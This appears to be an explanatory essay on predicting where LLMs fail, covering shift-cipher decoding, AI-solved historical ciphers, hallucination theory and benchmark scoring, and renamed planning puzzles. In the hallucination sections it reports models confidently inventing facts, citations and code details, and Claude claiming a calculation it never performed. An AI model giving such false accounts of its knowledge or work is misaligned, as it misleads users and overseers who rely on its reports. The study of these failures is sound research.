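| Task | What varied | Accuracy when common or likely | Accuracy when rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | The answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |
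| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

The likely answers were ordinary sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make unlikely ones, the researchers replaced some words and shuffled the rest, producing sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

The pattern was even clearer across all shifts from 1 to 25. The most common shifts online are 1, which people use to explain the idea, 3, which Julius Caesar used, and 13. GPT-4 was right at least half the time on those three and less than 3% of the time on each of the others. Some of its wrong answers were famous quotations, including Hamlet's "To be or not to be", as one would expect from a model that can hardly decode the text and produces likely English instead. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, but its accuracy also jumped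 at 13.

Tokenization can't easily explain these results, since it makes letters no harder to identify with a shift of 12 than with 13. The models also did well when McCoy and colleagues tested their ability to spell their tokens. As the researchers had expected, how common the input was mattered less than how likely the answer was, and on most tasks it had little or no effect.

Equal accuracy on common and rare shifts would have counted against this forecast, but not against the bare claim that LLMs only predict text. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for LLMs than others, not that LLMs can't do the harder ones. They expected more careful prompting to raise accuracy without removing the differences, and they expected running code to work well.

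### The same test on a reasoning model

Reasoning models were a harder test of the argument. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) presented a first version of it a year before OpenAI released o1, whose training included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. If the effects came only from next-word prediction, further training of a different kind might remove them.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues report that o1 decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. It did nearly as well on the least likely messages as GPT-4 had done on likely ones, but its gap between likely and unlikely messages was no smaller than GPT-4's.

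On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare tasks, often scoring close to 100%, which left little room for a difference to show. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder, and o1 then did better on the common versions. When every word in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When the hidden sentence was unlikely, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12.

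The amount of reasoning also differed. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it got all of them right. With second letters, which people rarely use, it got 99.9% right but used far more tokens. A user who paid by the token would therefore have paid more for the second task, even though the answers were almost equally accurate.

Writing out the steps doesn't fully remove the effect either. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes tests of all 25 shifts with prompts that led models to decode one letter at a time. This helped, but the results were far from perfect. One likely reason is that the model also produces the steps by predicting text, so a probable word can still replace the correct one.

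### The historical ciphers of 2026

In February 2026, Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, wrote on his blog, Cryptiana (2026), about a puzzle from a television series. The puzzle is a 36-digit number whose prime factorization is 2⁵ × 3¹⁴ × 5⁹ × 7⁷ × 11¹³ × 13¹. The exponents, read as positions in the alphabet, spell "ENIGMA". Tomokiyo remarked that AI had failed at this simple task, but he didn't say which model he had tried.

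By October, AI had solved most of the ciphers on his list, nearly all of them within a few weeks, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. AFP attributed dozens of new solutions to the release of the latest general-purpose models. A user who had relied on February's failure to predict what models could do in September would have been badly wrong.

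The best-known solution is of a letter that Napoleon's stepson Eugène sent to General Marmont in 1809. It contains about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds. Common letters of the alphabet have several signs each, so simply looking for the most frequent sign doesn't work. Carter Church, an engineer with no experience of codebreaking, gave GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan and one prompt. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the model transcribed the signs, searched the web and found a partial key that a historian had published without connecting it to this letter. The key gave the meaning of 33 signs, which made up about a third of the text.

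The model then helped build a program to work out the remaining signs, according to Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026). The widely reported six hours was the model's running time, and Church spent a few evenings on the project. The solution is credible because Tomokiyo reviewed it and Napoleon's surviving instructions to Eugène set out what the letter should contain.

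Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a different sort of cipher in August. In 1653 the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart printed two lines of 32 numbers each after a series of 32 petitions. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, reports that the model found the rule in 44 minutes. Each number gives the position of a word in the corresponding petition, and the first letter of that word is a letter of the message. The first number is 5, and the fifth word of the first petition begins with O. The message is a rhyming prayer that begins "O God uphold King Charls the Second". A wrong rule would be very unlikely to produce two rhyming lines of exactly 32 letters each.

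### What remains of the argument

These solutions seem at first to refute McCoy and colleagues, whose paper advised caution about using LLMs for rare tasks. Few tasks are rarer than reading a cipher that one man used in 1809, so anyone who had strictly followed that advice in 2026 would not have tried an LLM on it.

But in their experiments, models had to answer straight away, with the rule given and no tools. Astra and Fable worked on the historical ciphers for a long time, searched for sources and wrote programs. A program applies a shift of 12 as easily as a shift of 13, and it doesn't replace an odd word with a likely one. For example, Fable recovered all but nine letters of a longer cipher by Urquhart, and those nine came out as "conerthto". GPT-4 had tended to turn unlikely text into something more familiar, but Fable reported that these letters made no sense and left a gap.

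A preference for likely text can also help a codebreaker. Someone who doesn't know the key has to compare possible keys, and the best sign of a right one is that it produces sensible language. Once the shift is known, it alone determines the message, so the codebreaker should ignore how likely the message is. The historical messages were prayers and military reports, which make sense once decoded. None was a shuffled sentence, so they couldn't show whether Astra or Fable still has more trouble with unlikely answers.

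These cases are also a selection of successes. Jaff had tried other models for months without a verified solution, then asked Fable to choose a cipher whose answer it could check, avoiding the very hardest. Church also looked for a suitable cipher to demonstrate what Astra could do. Tomokiyo's list is better evidence, because he compiled it before the models arrived and most of the ciphers on it have since been solved. He expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years, because there is less related material for AI to use. His forecast is useful, and it is based more on missing information than on how common the task is.

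The argument is therefore much less useful in practice for predicting how well agents that can run code and check their results will do. It is still a reasonable guide to quick answers without tools. The results for o1 show that reasoning alone may not be enough to remove the effect, but they don't show how large it is in the models of late 2026. A user could estimate this by encoding twenty ordinary sentences and twenty shuffled ones, half of each with a shift of 13 and half with a shift of 12, and asking the model to decode each in a new conversation with tools switched off. If the model gets them all right, the length of its reasoning may still show which were harder.

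When a model decodes a message without using code, a fluent result is weak evidence that the decoding is right, because the model may have guessed what someone would have written. Encoding the answer again with a simple program is a better check. With a shift of 13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq", so GPT-4's mistake would have shown up as a single wrong letter.

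## Invented facts and citations

A model that substitutes a likely word for the right one can do the same with a date, a name or a book title. Researchers call the resulting false but plausible statement a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT named the right university but gave the wrong title and a date one year too late. DeepSeek and Llama each invented a different title and placed the degree at Harvard and MIT, respectively.

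People who expect language models to invent facts and citations disagree about which statements are likely to be wrong. Some start from the premise that a model is indifferent to truth, and conclude that any of its statements may be false. Others reason from how models are trained. They expect errors mostly on facts that are rare in the training text, and they expect the model to have some internal signal of whether it can answer correctly. If the second group is right, a user can check far fewer statements and still catch most of the errors.

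### Indifference to truth

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) takes the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A bullshitter in this sense doesn't care whether what they say is true, like a student trying to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading, whereas a liar wants someone to believe something the liar thinks is false.

Hicks and colleagues' main argument is that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text, not accurate text. Hicks and colleagues call this indifference "soft" bullshit. They suggest more tentatively that ChatGPT may also produce "hard" bullshit, because it passes itself off as an ordinary conversation partner. Hard bullshit requires an intention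 to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

They also say that their description predicts ChatGPT's behavior better than the word "hallucination" does. That word suggests the model has misperceived something, so people try to correct what it perceives by connecting it to a database or search engine. In 2024 they thought this had met with "limited if any success".

If a model is indifferent to truth, it should sound equally sure of true and false statements, and it should often invent an answer when it could reply that it doesn't know. The three dissertation titles fit this well. But indifference to truth is a poor guide to which answers will be wrong. Most readers would find a wrong birthday for Einstein as convincing as the right one, yet models seldom get it wrong. Hicks and colleagues can explain this, since they accept that true sentences are often more likely than false ones.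 But using that explanation to predict errors requires asking what the training text contains, which is how the rival forecast works.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Santosh Vempala first worked out the rival forecast mathematically in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 paper extended their argument to cover questions and the answer "I don't know".

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays ten times. Einstein's appears five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two local people once each, in their obituaries. If you remove one of the ten mentions at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't include that birthday. So if the next question is about a person chosen in the same way as the people in the text, there is roughly a 20% chance that the text never gave that person's birthday. A model that has to guess will pick the right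 date about one time in 365, so it will get nearly all of these questions wrong.

Alan Turing devised this method of estimating how much a sample has missed. Kalai and colleagues use the term "singleton rate" for the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once. The once-seen facts serve only to estimate how many people the model has never read about. The proof doesn't require the model to get the once-seen facts themselves wrong. A model with a perfect memory would know both obituary birthdays and would still fail on people it had never read about.

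Ten mentions are far too few for the proof, which gives the following floor with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If the text mentions birthdays 100 million times and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday, then s is 20%. With 364 wrong dates, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points, and the third is about 1.5. The floor is therefore about 18%, minus δ.

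The proof assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so nobody could work out one birthday from others. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is one way to write each fact, and that people ask about each fact as often as the text mentions it. Errors in the text would probably make the model worse. The floor is weaker when there are fewer possible answers, and for yes-or-no questions, where E is 1, the formula guarantees nothing. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 version needed a further assumption about probabilities. Without it, the guarantee disappears once the training text is large enough compared with the number of statements it leaves out.

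The most important assumption is that δ is small, which means that the model is well calibrated. Calibration here concerns the probabilities that a model assigns to pieces of text, not the confidence it expresses in words. If δ is zero, texts to which the model assigns high probability make up the same share of its output as of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text poorly and its δ would be large. The lower bound on the error rate therefore applies to a model straight after pretraining, and post-training can bring the rate below that bound by teaching the model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a program with a list of known answers and a calculator could decline everything else.

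How likely a model is to get a fact wrong depends on how often its training text repeats that fact, not on producing one word at a time, which human speakers also do. Users should expect few errors about national capitals and many about details from a single obituary or the minutes of a town meeting.

Citations don't fit this forecast well. Publications usually appear many times in training text, on authors' websites and in other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in a revised version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Yet Hicks and colleagues describe a lawyer who used ChatGPT to prepare a brief in which most of the cited cases did not exist. They also describe researchers who asked ChatGPT for evidence and received five references. None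 of the titles existed, and the identification numbers belonged to unrelated papers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse way to store titles than a database. That may be true, but it explains errors people already knew about, and the floor would not have led anyone to predict them.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to decline, but models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing invented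 facts.

Choosing a model by accuracy alone can favor one that makes more errors, because accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined questions. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors.

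Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test penalizes errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, for example, the threshold is 75%. The same threshold applies to a user deciding whether to give a model a question.

The interpretability company Goodfire gives another reason for slow progress. Tests can check code at once, but checking a claim in a biography takes an expert or a model with web search. Goodfire considers both too slow and expensive to provide rewards at the scale that reinforcement learning needs. This explanation fits Karpathy's verifiability rule and implies that factual recall will improve more slowly than mathematics. It is also compatible with the view of Kalai and colleagues that test scoring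 causes models to guess. Their evidence for this is indirect, because neither of their papers trains a model under different scoring rules.

### Signals of what a model knows

The rival forecast also requires a signal that distinguishes known from unknown facts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports finding one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it has too little information are active by default, and a familiar name activates other features that suppress them. Claude answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't know.

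To check that these features affected the answer, the researchers activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and Claude answered that he plays chess. Declining to answer seems to come from post-training, because when the researchers removed the dialogue format, the model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball".

The signal can misfire when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, and Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Karpathy's name had partly suppressed Claude's default of declining to answer, and a well-known paper in his field was a plausible guess. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Claude declined.

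A model may be more likely to invent a minor detail about a famous person than about a complete stranger, because the famous name makes it more likely to answer. The evidence comes from a few examples in one model, though, and Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's calculations. Models also don't always decline to answer when a term is unfamiliar. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

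A model can also have an internal signal of what it knows but hardly use it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports on a family of Polish language models whose internal activity separated known from unknown subjects almost perfectly. Yet the models said "I don't know" only twice in 2,520 answers. This resembles the behavior that Hicks and colleagues describe, since Frankfurt's bullshitter may well know the truth but doesn't let it affect what he says. Claude's answers about Batkin and Batson did depend on what it knew. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, and Anthropic's researchers found no trace of one. Anthropic applies Frankfurt's term to this behavior too. It is therefore better to treat indifference to truth as varying with the training and the question than as a fixed property of all language models.

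Post-training can also make the probabilities a model learns in pretraining less reliable. In 2023 OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. Before reinforcement learning the two matched closely, so the model was well calibrated, but afterwards they matched less well. Kalai and colleagues cite this as an example of post-training moving a model away from the goal of predicting text. Chatbot users normally can't see these probabilities or the model's internal activity.

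### Error rates on obscure questions

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models from the second half of 2025, using default settings. One question asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. They then tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice, compared its answers and declined if they disagreed. The percentages below follow from their published scores:

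| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Newer models have replaced all four, and the rates are a poor guide to performance on everyday questions, which are usually much less obscure. Claude got the fewest questions right, but it made far fewer errors than GPT-5 or Grok because it declined to answer a third of the questions. When prompted always to give its best guess, it got 46% right, 9 percentage points more than before. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about a quarter of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 55% of those it had chosen to answer. It had therefore tended to decline questions it was more likely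 to get wrong, but the answers it did give were still far from reliable.

Asking twice removed about two-thirds of the errors made by Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but only a third of Claude's. Of the remaining answers, 87% of Gemini's were right, compared with 63% of Claude's. A user who assumed that errors in repeated answers were independent would have trusted those answers too much.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt also helped. With a penalty of one point, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question. With a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the stated penalty made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right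 was above 75%. Users can reasonably ask a model to answer only when it is sure, but stating a threshold doesn't guarantee that its answers will be that accurate.

### The lossy encyclopedia

Willison (2025) offers a rule of thumb for predicting when an LLM will fail on rare facts by comparing it to a lossy encyclopedia. Lossy compression shrinks a file by discarding detail, so a photograph might keep its outlines but lose its fine texture. Similarly, a model has absorbed a huge number of facts but not all of their details. Users need to recognize which questions depend on details that may be missing.

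His example of a question that fails the test came from someone who wondered why an LLM couldn't produce a starter project for Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, on a Raspberry Pi Pico board with a particular display chip. Every setting in such a project has to be exactly right, and few people have published one for that combination. The question "What does a display driver do?" would pass, because thousands of texts explain it and an answer can be useful without matching any of them word for word.

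The rule works better if the user also considers how many texts repeat the detail. Einstein's birthday is an exact detail, but models rarely get it wrong because so many texts give it. The Zephyr project is risky because its details are both exact and rare. For such questions, Willison recommends giving the model a correct example to work from. An agent that can search for an example and test the resulting project may not need one from the user.

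When a model can search or is given documents, the fact no longer needs to be in its parameters, but the user has to predict whether the model will look for it, find a good source and report it accurately. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. Those studies and the case of the 1808 sketchbook, in which the sources GPT-6.2 Astra named were real, count against the low expectations of Hicks and colleagues. But Kalai and colleagues warn that the incentive to guess remains when a search finds nothing.

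Suppose a model searches for the answers to 100 questions. It finds 90 and reports them correctly 98% of the time, which produces about two errors. If it guesses on the other ten and gets three right, it makes seven more errors. Most of its errors then come from questions where the search failed, and it could have avoided these by saying that it had not found an answer. Users can therefore learn a lot by asking which source supports each fact, and they can treat an answer without one as a guess.

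The source needs checking too. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested what models do when someone asks for code that is impossible to write or that relies on things that don't exist. The most common response from every model was to invent something confidently. Some answers included a version number or a quotation from a manufacturer's manual, which makes people think someone has looked the matter up. Models that invented less often were somewhat more likely to say that something was wrong before going ahead anyway, although this could be due to chance. Users should take such a warning seriously even if a complete answer follows.

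Confirming that a cited work exists would catch an invented court case or dissertation title. It would not catch Claude's answer about Karpathy, since the paper is real and only the author is wrong. ChatGPT's five references also had real identification numbers, so a user who checked only that each number led to a paper would have accepted all five. To rely on a citation, the user has to open the work, compare its title and authors with what the model wrote, and find the passage that supports the claim.

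## Puzzles designed to rule out recall

A model can answer a question about Einstein's birthday by recall alone. Recall helps less with a problem whose solution nobody has written down, and many people who say that LLMs do not think expect them to fail on such problems. Several research groups have tested this with puzzles on which recall should help little, and some of them also predicted how models would do.

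### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, holds a testable version of this view. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argues that LLMs do "approximate retrieval". A database returns exactly what it stores, whereas an LLM rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text. The result can mix several sources and match none of them, so it may look original.

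Kambhampati accepts that retrieval can produce correct answers. A job candidate who explains why manhole covers are round may have worked it out or studied a list of interview questions, and the interviewer can't tell which from the answer. So he looked for a change that would hurt retrieval but not planning. His group used Blocks World, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the group's puzzles. The researchers then renamed the actions and objects but kept the rules the same. Conventional planning programs search through the possible moves, so renaming doesn't affect them, but a system that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should do much worse. GPT-4's success rate fell sharply.

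A model that only retrieves should therefore do much worse on renamed puzzles than on ordinary ones. Kambhampati published this argument six months before OpenAI released o1, so reasoning models were a fair test of it.

### One puzzle in two vocabularies

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, print one puzzle in both versions. A blue block sits on an orange one, with a red and a yellow block beside them on the table, and the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. In the renamed version, blue is object b and orange is object c:

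| | Ordinary wording | Renamed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange | Object b craves object c |
| Goal | Orange is on blue | Object c craves object b |
| Move 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast object b from object c |
| Move 2 | Put down blue | Succumb object b |
| Move 3 | Pick up orange | Attack object c |
| Move 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome object c from object b |

The renamed prompt includes every rule in full. For example, one can "attack" an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of it and there is "harmony". In the ordinary version, this means one can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, it is on the table and the hand is empty.

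The researchers gave each model 600 puzzles with three to five blocks, in both wordings and without a worked example:

| Model | Solved, ordinary wording | Solved, renamed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

The retrieval view predicted the results in the first two rows well. The researchers also gave GPT-4 a key that translated each renamed term back into blocks and hands. A model that could translate the terms and solve the ordinary puzzles should have solved about as many of the renamed ones, but GPT-4 solved only 10%.

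The result for o1-preview, an early version of o1, is harder to interpret. It solved more than half of the renamed puzzles, which a system that only retrieves should not be able to do, but a planner that worked purely from the rules would not have solved 270 fewer puzzles because the names changed. The renamed puzzles might have been in o1-preview's training data, so Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, and it still solved 37%. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a longer study of o1, it solved 94% of another kind of planning puzzle and 52% of the disguised version.

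o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 larger puzzles that needed at least 20 moves, even in the ordinary wording. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 puzzles with impossible goals, it labeled 27 as impossible and produced a full but useless plan for 54. A conventional planner solved all 600 of the original puzzles in about a quarter of a second each.

A model's score could drop after renaming even if the model does more than retrieve, because words like "attack" and "crave" bring in associations unrelated to the puzzle. People would probably make more mistakes with them too. Only a fall to almost zero, like GPT-4's, is strong evidence that a model had no general method.

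### Renamed puzzles since 2025

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated the test with much harder problems. They created 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including deliveries by truck and stacking puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and replaced every name with a random string for the second version. The models had no tools:

| Model | Solved, ordinary wording | Solved, random strings | Loss |
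|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

Three leading conventional planners solved between 204 and 234 tasks in either version. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, behaved as Kambhampati would have expected, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many tasks written in random strings as the best planner did. On the stacking puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with random strings (39 of 45) than with ordinary words (35).

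Recall could still have helped if Gemini had recognized a familiar puzzle behind the random strings. Its written reasoning shows that it often did, for example by identifying Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules. But it recognized only four of the eight kinds of task. Adding up the published results for the four it never recognized gives 141 tasks solved in ordinary wording and 134 in random strings. For the other four, the totals are 104 and 97. The drop was seven tasks in each group, so recognizing the puzzle doesn't explain why renaming lowered Gemini's score so little.

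The wording still affected Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, as o1 had on unusual acronyms, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, disguised stacking puzzles as abstract problems about rewriting a graph. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for many of these, but it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks, whereas it solved ordinary versions with more than 100. The researchers also tried puzzles with two goal blocks in each tower, so that clearing one tower at a time was no longer the best approach. Gemini solved about as many as before, but its plans were 25% to 35% longer than necessary. It seems to have learned a good method for the usual arrangement but no equally good one for the less usual arrangement.

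Older models are more sensitive to wording. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gradually renamed the terms in 40 small stacking puzzles. The open model Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5% with the ordinary names and 40% when every name was meaningless. It always produced a plan, so users could not spot its failures by looking for unanswered puzzles.

### Apple's "Illusion of Thinking"

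In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models also reach a limit as puzzles get bigger. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the model had to list every move.

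In the river-crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too, because the agents poach each other's clients. With three pairs and a boat for two people, a solution takes 11 crossings.

The reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on small puzzles but solved almost none beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

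Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. One of his objections is that long solutions may not fit in the output. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. That can't explain failures at eight disks, where the moves need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models sometimes stop before reaching the limit, and quotes an output that gives the reason as "to avoid making this too long". But in an appendix added later, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before length became a problem.

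His objection to the river-crossing puzzle was correct. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted every answer to those cases as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed the mistake. Shojaee and colleagues then dropped those cases, but pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

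Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The models therefore had a correct method in some form, and a user who needed the moves could have got them by asking for a program. The models may have recalled the method rather than worked it out, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise with solutions in many textbooks.

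### How small errors add up

A sudden collapse may look like the point where a model stops understanding the puzzle, but steady small errors can produce one too. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right with probability p, whatever happened before. Its chance of a perfect solution with n disks is

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Disks | Moves | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
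| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

With 99.9% accuracy on every move, the model solves most seven-disk puzzles but hardly any twelve-disk puzzles. Its success rate falls so steeply because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. With so many moves, a small improvement in accuracy per move can also turn near-certain failure into frequent success.

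This calculation shows that a collapse can happen without any loss of understanding, but it doesn't fit Apple's results closely. If the first mistake in an eight-disk puzzle typically comes around move 40, the model gets about 98% of moves right. At that rate, it should solve a five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only a little more than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles, so its accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger ones.

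Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found one reason for such a decline. They asked models to look up the numbers attached to a series of words and keep a running total, a task that needed no planning. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns it had the correct total less than half the time. When the researchers planted mistakes in the model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes of its own. Reasoning models did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single answer. These findings support the rule of restarting a cluttered conversation, at least for models that answer immediately.

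Raju and Netrapalli (2026) also found, in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, that a constant error rate fits the data poorly. They propose that slight inaccuracies in how a model weighs earlier tokens add up over a long task until the model writes a wrong token. Their formula predicts near-perfect accuracy on short tasks and a steep fall as tasks get longer. It fitted most of the eight repetitive tasks they tried but failed completely in one case.

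Models also fail on long tasks when they are given the whole plan, so a collapse on long puzzles is weak evidence that a model can't reason. Apple's models may have already known the method and made mistakes in carrying it out, which would explain why putting it in the prompt didn't help.

If execution is the problem, checking each step should help, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that it does. The researchers solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for one move at a time, repeating each request until one answer led every other by a set number of votes, and threw out answers that showed signs of trouble. Suppose a model gets a move right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and there is only one plausible wrong move. With a required lead of four votes, the wrong move wins about once in 100 million times,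 so the chance of getting all million moves right is about 99%. Voting would not help with a move that the model consistently got wrong.

Small errors can't explain the river-crossing failures, though. A model that got 98% of crossings right would complete all 11 about 80% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples, because river-crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web. This explanation fits the retrieval view and may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Another possibility is that river crossing requires more real choices. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines every move. In river crossing, the boat can carry many combinations of people, and a poor choice may not cause trouble until several crossings later.

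### Chollet's tests of novelty

Renaming a puzzle or making it longer leaves the underlying problem the same. The AI researcher François Chollet instead designed a test in which every problem has a different rule. In his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), released in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) say in *ARC Prize 2024* that the test measures how well a system handles new tasks it can't prepare for. The best score in the 2024 competition was 55.5%, against a target of 85%.

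A second version with harder puzzles followed in 2025. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second, though scores below 5% may be noise. The drop is much larger than one would expect if o3 had acquired a general ability to solve such puzzles. The retrieval view fits the result better, because it implies that success on one set of puzzles may not carry over to a less familiar one.

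LLMs soon scored well above that 3%, so it was not a limit on what they could do. By December 2025, ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

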